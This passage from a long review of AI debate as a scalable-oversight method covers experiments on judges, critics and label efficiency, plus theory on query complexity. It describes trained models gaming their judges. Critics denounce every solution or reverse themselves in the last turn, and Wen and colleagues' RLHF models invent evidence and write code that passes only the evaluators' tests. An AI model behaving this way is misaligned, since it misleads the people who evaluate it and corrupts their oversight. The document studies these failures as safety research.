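### Had the players stopped improving?

In self-play, the win rate stays flat if the proposer and critic improve at the same pace, so a developer can't use it to tell whether learning has stopped. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which a proposer from one point in training debates critics from slightly earlier and later points, 5% of training apart.

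Proposers from later in training won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. Neither trend was consistent after those points. Validation accuracy also levelled off at around 40%, which supports the view that both players had largely stopped improving.

The researchers saw no clear cycling, in which each player keeps changing strategy to beat the other's latest one. They could have missed a slow cycle, because every opponent came from a nearby point in training. Stable play also does not prove that the players reached the equilibrium that debate theory assumes, in which no available strategy would do better. The researchers do not know why accuracy stopped short of the level that ground-truth training reached.

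### Fewer problems, faster hacking

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a random fifth of the problems, keeping every other setting the same, and everything happened sooner. In ground-truth training, accuracy rose faster on the training problems but ended lower on new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. In the judge-only baseline, the reward also rose faster on the training problems, but the gap between training problems and new ones widened much less.

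The baseline's reward carried over to new problems because the baseline had mostly learned to please the judge. A remark that imitates a favourable verdict works on any problem, but a method for counting typing orders may not help with a different one. The researchers conclude that learning to convince and exploit a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics.

A small gap between a model's reward on practised problems and on new ones can simply mean that the tricks work on both, though developers usually take it as a good sign. In the full-size runs too, the gap was much smaller with a model judge than with an answer key, both in the baseline and in debate.

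The result also suggests that a limited number of verdicts is better used on varied problems than on repeated attempts at a few. In the smaller run, the judge assessed the same number of solutions per step but on a fifth as many problems, and the trained model did worse on new problems. Gao and colleagues found something similar for reward models, which improved more with new comparisons than with extra passes over old ones. Selecting problems carefully may not stop a model from learning to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model could learn tricks from even a small number of problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them on all the others.

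These effects were described for the baseline and for ground-truth training. It is still unknown whether debate training also needs a wide range of problems, though a critic's use of capital letters would presumably carry over as easily as a proposer's false verdicts.

### Better answers from a judge that rejects them

A second experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, shows what can happen when the critic has the advantage. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. The main judge was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, though Qwen3-30B was the judge in other runs.

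Answer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate led to higher accuracy than the judge-only baseline but lower accuracy than ground-truth training, as its designers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the methods were hard to tell apart because the judge could classify nearly every solution correctly from the start.

In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly denounce every solution, correct or not, as incomplete or far below the standard of a proof. It also learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge became less accurate in the same way, but more slowly.

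Answers kept improving under such a judge because this kind of training compares several solutions to the same problem and favours those that score above the average. Only the difference in reward between right and wrong answers matters. In the hypothetical table above, the judge that the critic has hacked accepts 29% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, a difference of about 25 percentage points. The judge that the proposer has hacked accepts 99% and 90%, a difference of only nine points, so it gives the model a weaker training signal even though its verdicts are right far more often.

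The training signal disappears if the critic always wins, because right and wrong answers then earn the same reward. This may have happened when Kenton and colleagues let critics write at any length. A judge that rejects most correct answers is useless for auditing, even when it still works as a source of rewards.

Untrained critics don't seem to do this kind of damage. In the three pairings where debate worked in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. Those critics hadn't been trained to win, and they could agree with the proposer. Rewarding critics only for persuading the judge produces the spurious attacks.

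*RLAC* (2025) avoids that incentive by having an outside validator check the critic. The critic names a specific requirement that the output probably fails, and the validator tests whether it does. The result is used to train both the critic and the model that wrote the output. The method requires such a validator, but debate is intended for tasks that may not have one.

The MATH results are preliminary. Each curve comes from a single random seed, so differences between the methods could be chance. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems, and that the experimenters restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to fit its solutions within that limit. After looking at both experiments, Carro and colleagues still describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

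### Does the critic need training?

If trained critics learn to bluff, a developer might prefer to train only the proposer and use an ordinary model as the critic. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment examined this option with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. Instead of training any model, it simulated training with nested best-of-N sampling.

For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, gave the probability that the solution was correct after reading each exchange. The researchers could then calculate what a more strongly optimized debater would choose. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-n sampling picks the one at rank k is

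(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

Every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1, and the top-ranked one has about an 18% chance when n = 10. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, describes a critic that looks for the critique most damaging to a solution. The critic's choice determines each solution's expected score, and the proposer then chooses among the solutions by those scores. Proposer and critic can therefore be optimized separately and to any degree, which is difficult in real training.

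Avoiding training this way was expensive, taking about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and $500 per question, or about $14,000 for the study's 28 questions. When a model is the judge, nearly all of the money goes on generating the arguments. Judging cost about $3 per question here, although it covered some 50,000 exchanges.

The questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles on coloured grids) and miniF2F (formal proofs in Lean). Most were questions that Sonnet got right less than 60% of the time. When the proposer optimized against the judge alone, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the grid puzzles but fell on the programming questions, even though the judge accepted more of the chosen solutions. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy and reduced this judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

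On programming and puzzles, debate did better than a lone proposer even when Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debates used, so longer transcripts alone don't explain the gains. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate.

Optimizing the critic, by contrast, made no detectable difference overall. The group does not treat this as proof of no effect, because stronger selection relies on fewer of the sampled critiques, which makes the estimates noisier where a benefit would be largest. On five of the ten programming questions, a more optimized critic helped because it was more likely to present a numerical counterexample.

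In one of these counterexamples, a strong critique correctly rejected a proposed formula but miscalculated the true value, and the judge did not notice. The formula gave 6 for the average number of steps in a random walk that starts at a central point and must visit two neighbouring points. The true value is 5, because the walker takes one step out, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other point. A weak critique also gave 6 and so missed the error. The strong critique gave 4, and the judge's confidence in the solution fell to zero.

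Kenton and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In preliminary runs, they trained only the proposer and used frozen models as critics, and the results were similar to the judge-only baseline or worse.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of optimization | Reinforcement learning across many problems | Selection among samples, one question at a time |
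| Critiques behind each solution's score | One | Up to 50 |
| Fixed critic compared with judge alone | Similar or worse | Generally better |
| Optimized critic compared with judge alone | About 2 points better at the peak | Generally better |
| Optimized critic compared with fixed critic | Better | No detectable difference |

Both findings can hold because the methods differ. In reinforcement learning, the proposer faces the same critic on thousands of problems and can learn a way of writing that this critic never challenges. Selection within a single question can't produce such a general trick. It also applies much less optimization pressure, since the proposer only chooses among solutions that an untrained model has already written.

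The number of critiques matters too. Suppose a wrong solution looks slightly better than a right one, so the judge alone would prefer it. Two critiques of the right solution leave the judge's probability that it is correct at 0.8 and 0.6. One critique of the wrong solution misses the flaw and leaves the probability at 0.9, while another finds the flaw and lowers it to 0.1. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so the right solution wins even with an unoptimized critic, and selecting the harshest critique doesn't change the winner. A follow-up analysis of Arcadia Alignment's data supports this explanation. Most of the benefit came from averaging over many critiques, and selecting the most damaging one added little except on programming questions with rebuttals. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, each solution received only one critique, so when a fixed critic missed the flaw, training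 rewarded the mistake.

The critics also worked under different conditions. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so its critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, and the judge may have started to discount their critiques. Better critics might have gained more from optimization. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their frozen critics and don't report how capable those critics were compared with the model in training. A training run with a fixed critic that writes several critiques of each solution would help show which of these differences matters. If averaging is enough, developers could leave the critic untrained and avoid much of the bluffing, but each solution would need more critiques and more verdicts.

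## Has debate saved human labels compared with labelling answers directly?

None of the experiments reviewed here compares models trained with debate and with direct labelling using the same amount of human judging, so the evidence on this question is indirect. It comes from experiments with model judges and from figures on the accuracy and speed of each kind of verdict. This evidence suggests that debate can save human time when an answer is slow to check, but wastes time when careful direct labels are quick to produce.

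### What an equal-budget test would need

A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with direct labels and the other with debate verdicts. People from the same pool would spend the same total time judging for each copy. Checking both copies' answers against an answer key not used in training would then show which copy is right more often.

Comparing the two methods at one judging budget would not be enough to show whether debate saves human labels, because the result could depend on the target accuracy. Suppose direct labelling brings a model to 70% accuracy after 200 hours of judging and debate does so after 120. Debate has then saved 40% of the judging time at that accuracy. At 60%, direct labelling could need less judging, since debate training has to teach the model to criticise as well as to answer.

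The count of human labels would also have to include those used in preparation. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues needed trial and error to balance the game between proposer and critic, and they used an answer key to see how accuracy changed. A developer without a key would have to pay people to check the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking in advance that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, which also requires answers that somebody knows to be right or wrong.

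People who label answers directly should get the same practice and source material as the debate judges, and the model should be free to explain its answer to them. Otherwise, debate could appear to save labels just because the direct labellers were at a disadvantage.

The human time required doesn't seem to have prevented such a test. If each arm used 240 hours of human time to build a model judge, enough for 1,600 verdicts at nine minutes each, the two arms together would take about 480 hours. Khan and colleagues collected more than twice that much human judging for their 2024 experiment.

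### The closest training experiments

The 2026 mathematics experiment meets several of the conditions. Kenton and colleagues started both arms from the same model, used the same frozen judge with eight votes per solution, and kept the answer key out of training. But the judge was a model, and people taking nine minutes per vote would have needed 120 hours to judge a batch of 100 solutions.

Debate also took more training steps to reach its higher peak, so it probably spent more verdicts getting there.

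The researchers did match the number of judgments in one side experiment, which tested pairwise comparison rather than debate. The judge picked the better of two solutions. To keep the totals equal, the ordinary baseline received seven votes per solution instead of eight. With pairwise comparison, the model needed fewer judgments to learn to please the judge, but the method didn't help the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones.

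Arnesen and colleagues came close to an equal-budget comparison between debate and consultancy. Debate training used 20,032 model verdicts, or four for every three of its 15,024 pairs of speeches. The researchers describe the same procedure for the consultant, so its training would have used about as many. Debate training raised judge accuracy by four points, while consultancy training did not raise it.

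That result favors debate, but it doesn't show whether debate saved human labels, because both arms used the same judge and the same amount of human labelling.

### Judging with and without a debate

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested a narrower question: whether a judge labels answers better after a debate than without any help. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets of two-choice questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments, and four models of varying strength served as judges. The experiment involved no training.

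For three of the nine sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Debate made three of the four judges more accurate on these questions than they were unaided, but Gemma 7B, the weakest, did not improve. Every judge was most accurate when it read the article itself. If a developer can give the labeller the source, debate can save only reading time.

In five sets, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge could see everything the debaters could. As a judge, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did better alone. On the last set, which included images, debate made no significant difference.

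The researchers suspected that developers tune such models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, in which case some training on debates might help. Putting six worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference, although Khan and colleagues had gained six points from up to four examples in the reading test.

In all these comparisons, the models were told which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also separately analysed the cases where a model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary training. In those cases, adding an opponent did not make judges more accurate overall. On questions about an article the judge could not see, judges were more accurate with a lone advocate than with a debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did worse with a debate.

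Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the advocate was right on 84% of the questions in the five text-only sets, so a judge who approved every answer would score 84%. With an opponent, judges caught many more of the advocate's wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. A hypothetical case with 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones shows how that tradeoff could still be worthwhile.

| | Right answers approved (of 84) | Wrong answers approved (of 16) | Judge accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
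|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone advocate | 80 | 13 | 83% | 14 points |
| With an opponent | 72 | 7 | 81% | 42 points |

The judge who hears an opponent is less accurate but separates right answers from wrong ones by three times as much, and a model learns from that separation during training.

### Critics that know more than the judge

Most of the gains in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* are larger than those from 2024. Its measure is macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong answers so that blanket approval scores badly. For each of the two classes,

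F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the judge's "right" (or "wrong") verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the right (or wrong) answers that the judge identifies. If a model is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Debate beat consultancy in three pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1. The 7-point gain comes from a programming pairing in which a simpler judge prompt improved the consultancy baseline and so halved debate's lead.

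*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), added three mathematics pairings and gave scores for a judge who sees only the problem and the proposed answer. That condition is the closest in the data to direct labelling.

| Task and judge | Answer alone | Answer defended by its author | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
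| Logic, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat showing the judge the answer alone by 15 to 19 points in three of eight pairings and by about five in a fourth. It was roughly level in three others and behind in one. The choice of baseline matters most in mathematics. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, debate led consultancy by six points there, but only because the author's defence of the answer made the judge worse. The judge did as well with the answer alone as it did with debate.

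A critic helped a great deal on the logic puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of them on its own, but with a debate, its accuracy at classifying solutions was close to the maximum possible.

A commenter objected that macro-F1 favors judges who split their verdicts evenly, which debate encourages. Elasky and colleagues replied that this could explain about one point of the 14-point gain in the Qwen3.5-35B programming pairing. Debate still beat consultancy in plain accuracy, but by smaller margins of about 11 points on both sets of logic puzzles, 8 in that programming pairing, and 2.5 and 5 in two of the mathematics pairings.

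Debate's success in the original experiment depended partly on how often judges checked the critic's claims. In the three pairings where debate succeeded, judges had worked through the problem themselves for at least 78% of their correct verdicts, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one.

Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic, and their scores were within three points of the critic's own. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B judged 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap may exist because the questions the critic got wrong were harder. But a judge that mostly copies a better-informed critic adds little, and the developer could use the critic's opinion as the label without paying for a verdict. The judge is worth paying for once training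 gives the critic an incentive to mislead, which these untrained critics lacked.

### More accuracy from the same labels

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether debate could make better use of a fixed number of true labels. They used up to 20,000 examples from each of four datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions. They trained a weak model, Qwen-7B, on the true labels for half of the examples and used it to label the other half. They then trained the stronger Qwen-14B on those labels.

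In the debate version, two copies of Qwen-14B argued over each example for three turns, and the weak model then read the transcript along with the question. Four weak models did this separately, each with a different debate, and their averaged predictions became the labels. The 2024 paper *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* had described a similar arrangement, in which a weak model labels science questions after reading the final round of a debate.

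| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model, no debate | Strong model, one debate | Strong model, four debates | Strong model, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (preferred replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

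Lang and colleagues emphasise how far the strong model closes the accuracy gap between the weak model and a model trained on the answer key. On SciQ, debate raised the share of the gap closed from 44% to 76%, but the gap is only 3.4 points wide, so accuracy rose by 1.1 points. On AnthropicHH, the share doubled from 35% to 70%, but no model, including the one trained on the answer key, did noticeably better than chance.

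A single debate per example added at most 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from averaging over four debates. Averaging four weak models that had all read the same debate helped much less, so the variety of arguments seems to have mattered. Arcadia Alignment later found that most of the benefit from critiques also came from averaging over many of them.

Both versions used the same roughly 10,000 true labels per dataset, and debate produced slightly better answers. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison with fewer labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels debate could replace. Near the top of a learning curve, a one-point gain can take thousands of extra labels, but they would have to measure the curve to know whether that was true here. The strong model also learned by copying fixed labels, so it had no chance to discover what fooled the weak models, as it would have had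 in reinforcement learning.

Models replaced human labour on a large scale, writing 240,000 speeches per dataset (four debates of three speeches for each of 20,000 examples).

### What direct labelling can teach a model

Direct labels can also have no value. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and tested how this affected human evaluators. One model answered questions from the reading test and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it against a reward model built from human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and separately against one built from general user preferences.

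The researchers had too few human labels to fit a reward model for programming. Human evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests on a program, so the researchers imitated this check by rewarding a second model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's ratings.

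35 freelance readers and 10 computing or engineering students judged answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| | Reading, reward from debate-study verdicts | Reading, reward from user preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
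| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, so the accuracy gained per label was close to zero, however many labels were used. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed others. The reading model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to keep its arguments consistent.

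When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not the training method. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues' judge-only baseline, which used a model as the judge, deteriorated in a similar way, and adding a critic delayed the decline. No experiment has added a critic to the version with human evaluators.

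These results give a reason to use debate, but the readers who labelled answers directly were rushed. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, and the readers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time even before training. A developer who gave them more time would get a better baseline but pay more for labelling.

### Who supplied the labels

| Study | Human verdicts | Model verdicts | Answer-key labels | Baseline | Outcome for debate |
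|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | 1,611, to build the judge | 20,032, as rewards | 433 questions, for testing | Consultancy | Judge accuracy 77%, against 68% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | None | For testing, on 1,152 questions | For scoring | Judge alone | Better with hidden text, otherwise mixed |
| Wen and colleagues | About 500 per comparison, for testing, plus those behind the reward models | None | For scoring | Model before training | No debate; approval rose, correctness did not |
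| Lang and colleagues | None | Up to 10,000 per dataset, as training labels | Up to 10,000 per dataset, for training | Same labels, no debate | Answer accuracy up 0.6 to 1.1 points |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | For testing, on 119 to 988 problems per pairing | For scoring | Judge with the answer alone | Clearly better in four of eight pairings |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | None | Eight per solution, as rewards | For scoring and finding the peak | Judge with the solution alone | Peak answer accuracy up 2 points |

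In this table, only Arnesen and colleagues used human verdicts on debates, and they used them to build a judge. The two studies that compare trained models' answers with and without debate used no human judges.

### What a more accurate verdict is worth

Without a direct test, a calculation can show how much a better verdict might save. Suppose that each verdict is wrong with probability e, independently of the others and equally often for right and wrong answers. A developer wants to know which of two ways of solving a problem leads to right answers more often. If the true difference is D, the verdicts will show a difference of only

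(1 − 2e) × D,

because wrong verdicts blur the two together. With e = 0.5 the verdicts are coin tosses and the difference vanishes. The number of verdicts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so it is proportional to

1 / (1 − 2e)².

Realistic values of e come from the averages that Arnesen and colleagues measured for the same judge in their self-play experiment. The last column below assumes a true difference of ten points and the usual 5% significance and 80% power. A sample size of about 4 divided by the square of the visible difference is enough to meet those standards.

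| What the judge reads | Accuracy | Difference the verdicts show | Verdicts needed for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone consultant | 68% | 3.6 points | about 3,090 |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% | 5.0 points | 1,600 |
| Debate | 77% | 5.4 points | about 1,370 |
| A perfect judge's evidence | 100% | 10 points | 400 |

Using a lone consultant takes 2.25 times as many verdicts as using a debate, while using two separate consultants takes only 1.17 times as many. Most of the gain comes from showing the judge a case for each answer, as it does for accuracy.

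Needing fewer labels saves time only if debate's better verdicts don't take too much longer to reach. The time saving disappears once a debate verdict takes 2.25 times as long as a verdict on a single consultant, or 17% longer than a verdict on two consultants side by side. For example, if reading the two consultants' cases takes eight minutes, a debate has to take less than about nine minutes and twenty seconds.

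The same formula allows a rough comparison with direct labelling. Dividing the minutes per verdict by (1 − 2e)² gives the judging time needed to obtain as much information as one certainly correct label provides. The figures below for careful readers use the accuracy and timing that Pang and colleagues reported for the hard questions of the reading test. When each story has only one question, the time is assumed to be 16 minutes to read about 4,000 words and two minutes to answer.

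| Kind of label | Accuracy | Minutes each | Minutes per reliable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading, 20 questions per story | 89% | 3 | 5 |
| Debate (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 9 | 16 |
| Careful reading, one question per story | 89% | 18 | 29 |
| Hurried reading (Wen and colleagues, before training) | 57% | 3 | 149 |

Debate takes either three times as much human effort as direct labelling or less than a ninth as much, depending on which form of direct labelling it is compared with. These figures come from different people and different samples of questions, so only the large differences are meaningful. Careful reading takes about as much effort as debate when there are two questions per story, and less when there are three or more. Debate saves the most effort when a labeller would otherwise have to master long material to make one judgment, such as a technical report that a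 developer needs to check only once.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

The formula fails when judges share their mistakes. If 23 of every 100 questions involve a misconception that all the judges hold, ten verdicts per question will produce the same 23 errors as one. If debate corrected some of those shared errors, it would raise accuracy above what any number of direct labels could achieve. Otherwise, it would save far fewer labels than the formula predicts.

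It also assumes that the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If not, the term 1 − 2e should be replaced with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved. Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results with J, and debate's lead over consultancy remained significant in all five pairings where they had found one.

Training creates a more serious problem, because it rewards the model for exploiting the judge's errors, which changes the error rate. After a model was trained on the verdicts from the debate study, the readers that Wen and colleagues tested were wrong 58.5% of the time. The term 1 − 2e is then −0.17, which means the labels favor wrong answers, and more of them would push the model further toward those answers. The formula doesn't show this because squaring the term removes the minus sign, so it would wrongly suggest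 that 35 times as many labels could make up for the noise.

A debate opponent could save labels even if it didn't make the judge more accurate at the start of training. Suppose that direct labels and debate verdicts both begin with an error rate of 25%, and that training against direct labels raises their error rate to 45% while that of debate verdicts stays at 25%. Late in training, one debate verdict would then carry as much information as 25 direct labels. Under these assumptions, keeping the judge's error rate from rising would save far more labels than the two-point advantage of debate over two separate consultants.

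## How many verdicts does learning theory say debate training needs?

No theorem yet gives a usable number. The best-known results concern how much a judge has to check within one debate, which is only part of the cost:

human judgements = judgements per debate × debates that people judge.

If a judge had to check only one line of each debate, a check might take one minute instead of nine, but training on 20,000 debates would still take 20,000 checks.

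### Checking one step

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved the first result about a single debate. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. With a polynomial number of statements, such a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A judge that sees only an answer and one argument for it can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

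One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
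|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 9, 0 for 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | nothing left to divide |

The judge checks that each pair of figures adds up and then tests whether 9 is prime, which it is not, because it equals 3 × 3. Alice could have hidden her extra prime elsewhere, but a wrong total always means that the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob can pick that half. Sixteen numbers take four halvings, and a million take 20.

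Bob's job is harder than the judge's because he has to know the true counts. For ranges that end in a number hundreds of digits long, no known method could compute the counts in a reasonable time. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't account for this difficulty.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption for the honest debater. If a task takes T steps, the honest side needs only about T log T steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge needs the same number of human judgements however long the task is. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. In the prime example, Alice would write a running total after each number, and Bob would point to the entry where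 the total rises from 4 to 5 at the number 9. The limitation is that Alice has to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time.

This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. For judgements that vary from person to person, the number needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in the individual judgements can affect the final result. When Bob disputes a step, the published protocol collects about

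192 × (150K)² × ln 100

human judgements on it. With K = 1, that is almost 20 million judgements for one debate. A sharper standard inequality would reduce this to about 3.3 million, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The number is fixed in the sense that it doesn't grow with the task, but it can still be far too large to use.

### Twenty queries

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge can read and still always reach the right decision. Both debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the judge follows a fixed rule.

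If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Reading the gate's number takes log₂(s) bits, and checking the gate takes three more, one for its output and two for its inputs. There is also a lower limit. A judge who reads b bits, choosing each one in light of the last, can only ever consult 2ᵇ different positions. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, b must therefore be at least log₂(n). Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this limit by no more than three bits.

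The main theorem extends this to harder problems. The problems that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20. This is close to the lower limit. The upper bound can be higher, and would be 43 if checking the debate took a circuit of a trillion gates.

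These 20 or 43 queries make up one verdict, and the judge uses most of them to read which gate Bob has named. People don't read arguments one bit at a time, so the query counts can't be converted directly into minutes. The result does suggest that a judge's work could grow very slowly as tasks become longer, provided that the debaters narrow their dispute to one step. Free-form debates don't require them to do this.

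### From one model to every possible model

The number of debates is a question for statistics. The simplest case is a finished system whose error rate a developer wants to measure. The developer draws n questions at random and has each one judged independently. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured rate is off by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

To be within five points with 95% confidence, the developer needs

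n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

questions. At nine minutes each, judging them would take about 111 hours. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the difficulty of the questions, but a margin of 2.5 points would need four times as many. The result also assumes correct verdicts.

Training breaks a further assumption, that the developer fixed the system before drawing the questions. Training uses verdicts to choose among many possible systems, and the one with the best score may just have been lucky on those questions. To rule this out, the bound has to hold for all N candidates at once, which takes

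n = ln(40N) / (2 × 0.05²)

questions.

| Candidates covered | N | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One finished model | 1 | 738 |
| 100 models | 100 | 1,659 |
| A million models | 10⁶ | 3,501 |
| Every setting of 8 billion 16-bit parameters | 2 to the power of 128 billion | about 18 trillion |

Choosing among a million models takes fewer than five times as many questions as testing one, because n grows only with the logarithm of N. But a large model has so many possible settings that the logarithm of N is still very large. The last row matches the size of the Llama 3 model that Arnesen and colleagues trained on about 20,000 verdicts, which by this formula would be enough for a model with eight parameters.

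The bound is this weak because it covers every model the parameters could describe, including ones that memorise the training questions and fail on all others. Real training starts from a capable model and usually changes it only modestly. A bound covering only the models that training is likely to reach could be much smaller, but none of the debate papers discussed here derives one. This method can therefore prove little about large models, and its figure of 18 trillion is a poor forecast of what training would need.

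### Learning from repeated play

Even with enough verdicts to measure every candidate, training would still have to find a good one, and in debate the opponent complicates this by learning too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, analyzed this problem using regret, which is how much more a player would have won by always giving the single reply that worked best overall. If both players' average regret approaches zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

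A known algorithm adds random noise to each reply's past score and plays the reply with the highest noisy score. With N possible replies and T rounds, this keeps total regret to around √(T ln N). Average regret is then about √(ln N / T), so reaching an average of 0.05 takes roughly 400 × ln N rounds. If a reply is 1,000 bits long, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and that is about 277,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

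Those rounds cover repeated play of a single question. To cover all questions, the players would have to choose among whole policies, and with 8 billion parameters the same formula gives about 35 trillion rounds. This is also far too many, for the same reason.

The number of verdicts could be higher still. In every round, the algorithm needs a procedure that finds the reply with the best noisy score against everything the opponent has said so far. Finding that reply requires knowing how the judge would have ruled on replies that nobody gave. Chen and colleagues count each use of this procedure as one step, so their bound covers the number of rounds but not the verdicts needed within each one. Without the noise, no efficient algorithm can in general get regret below about √N, which is far too large to be useful when N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

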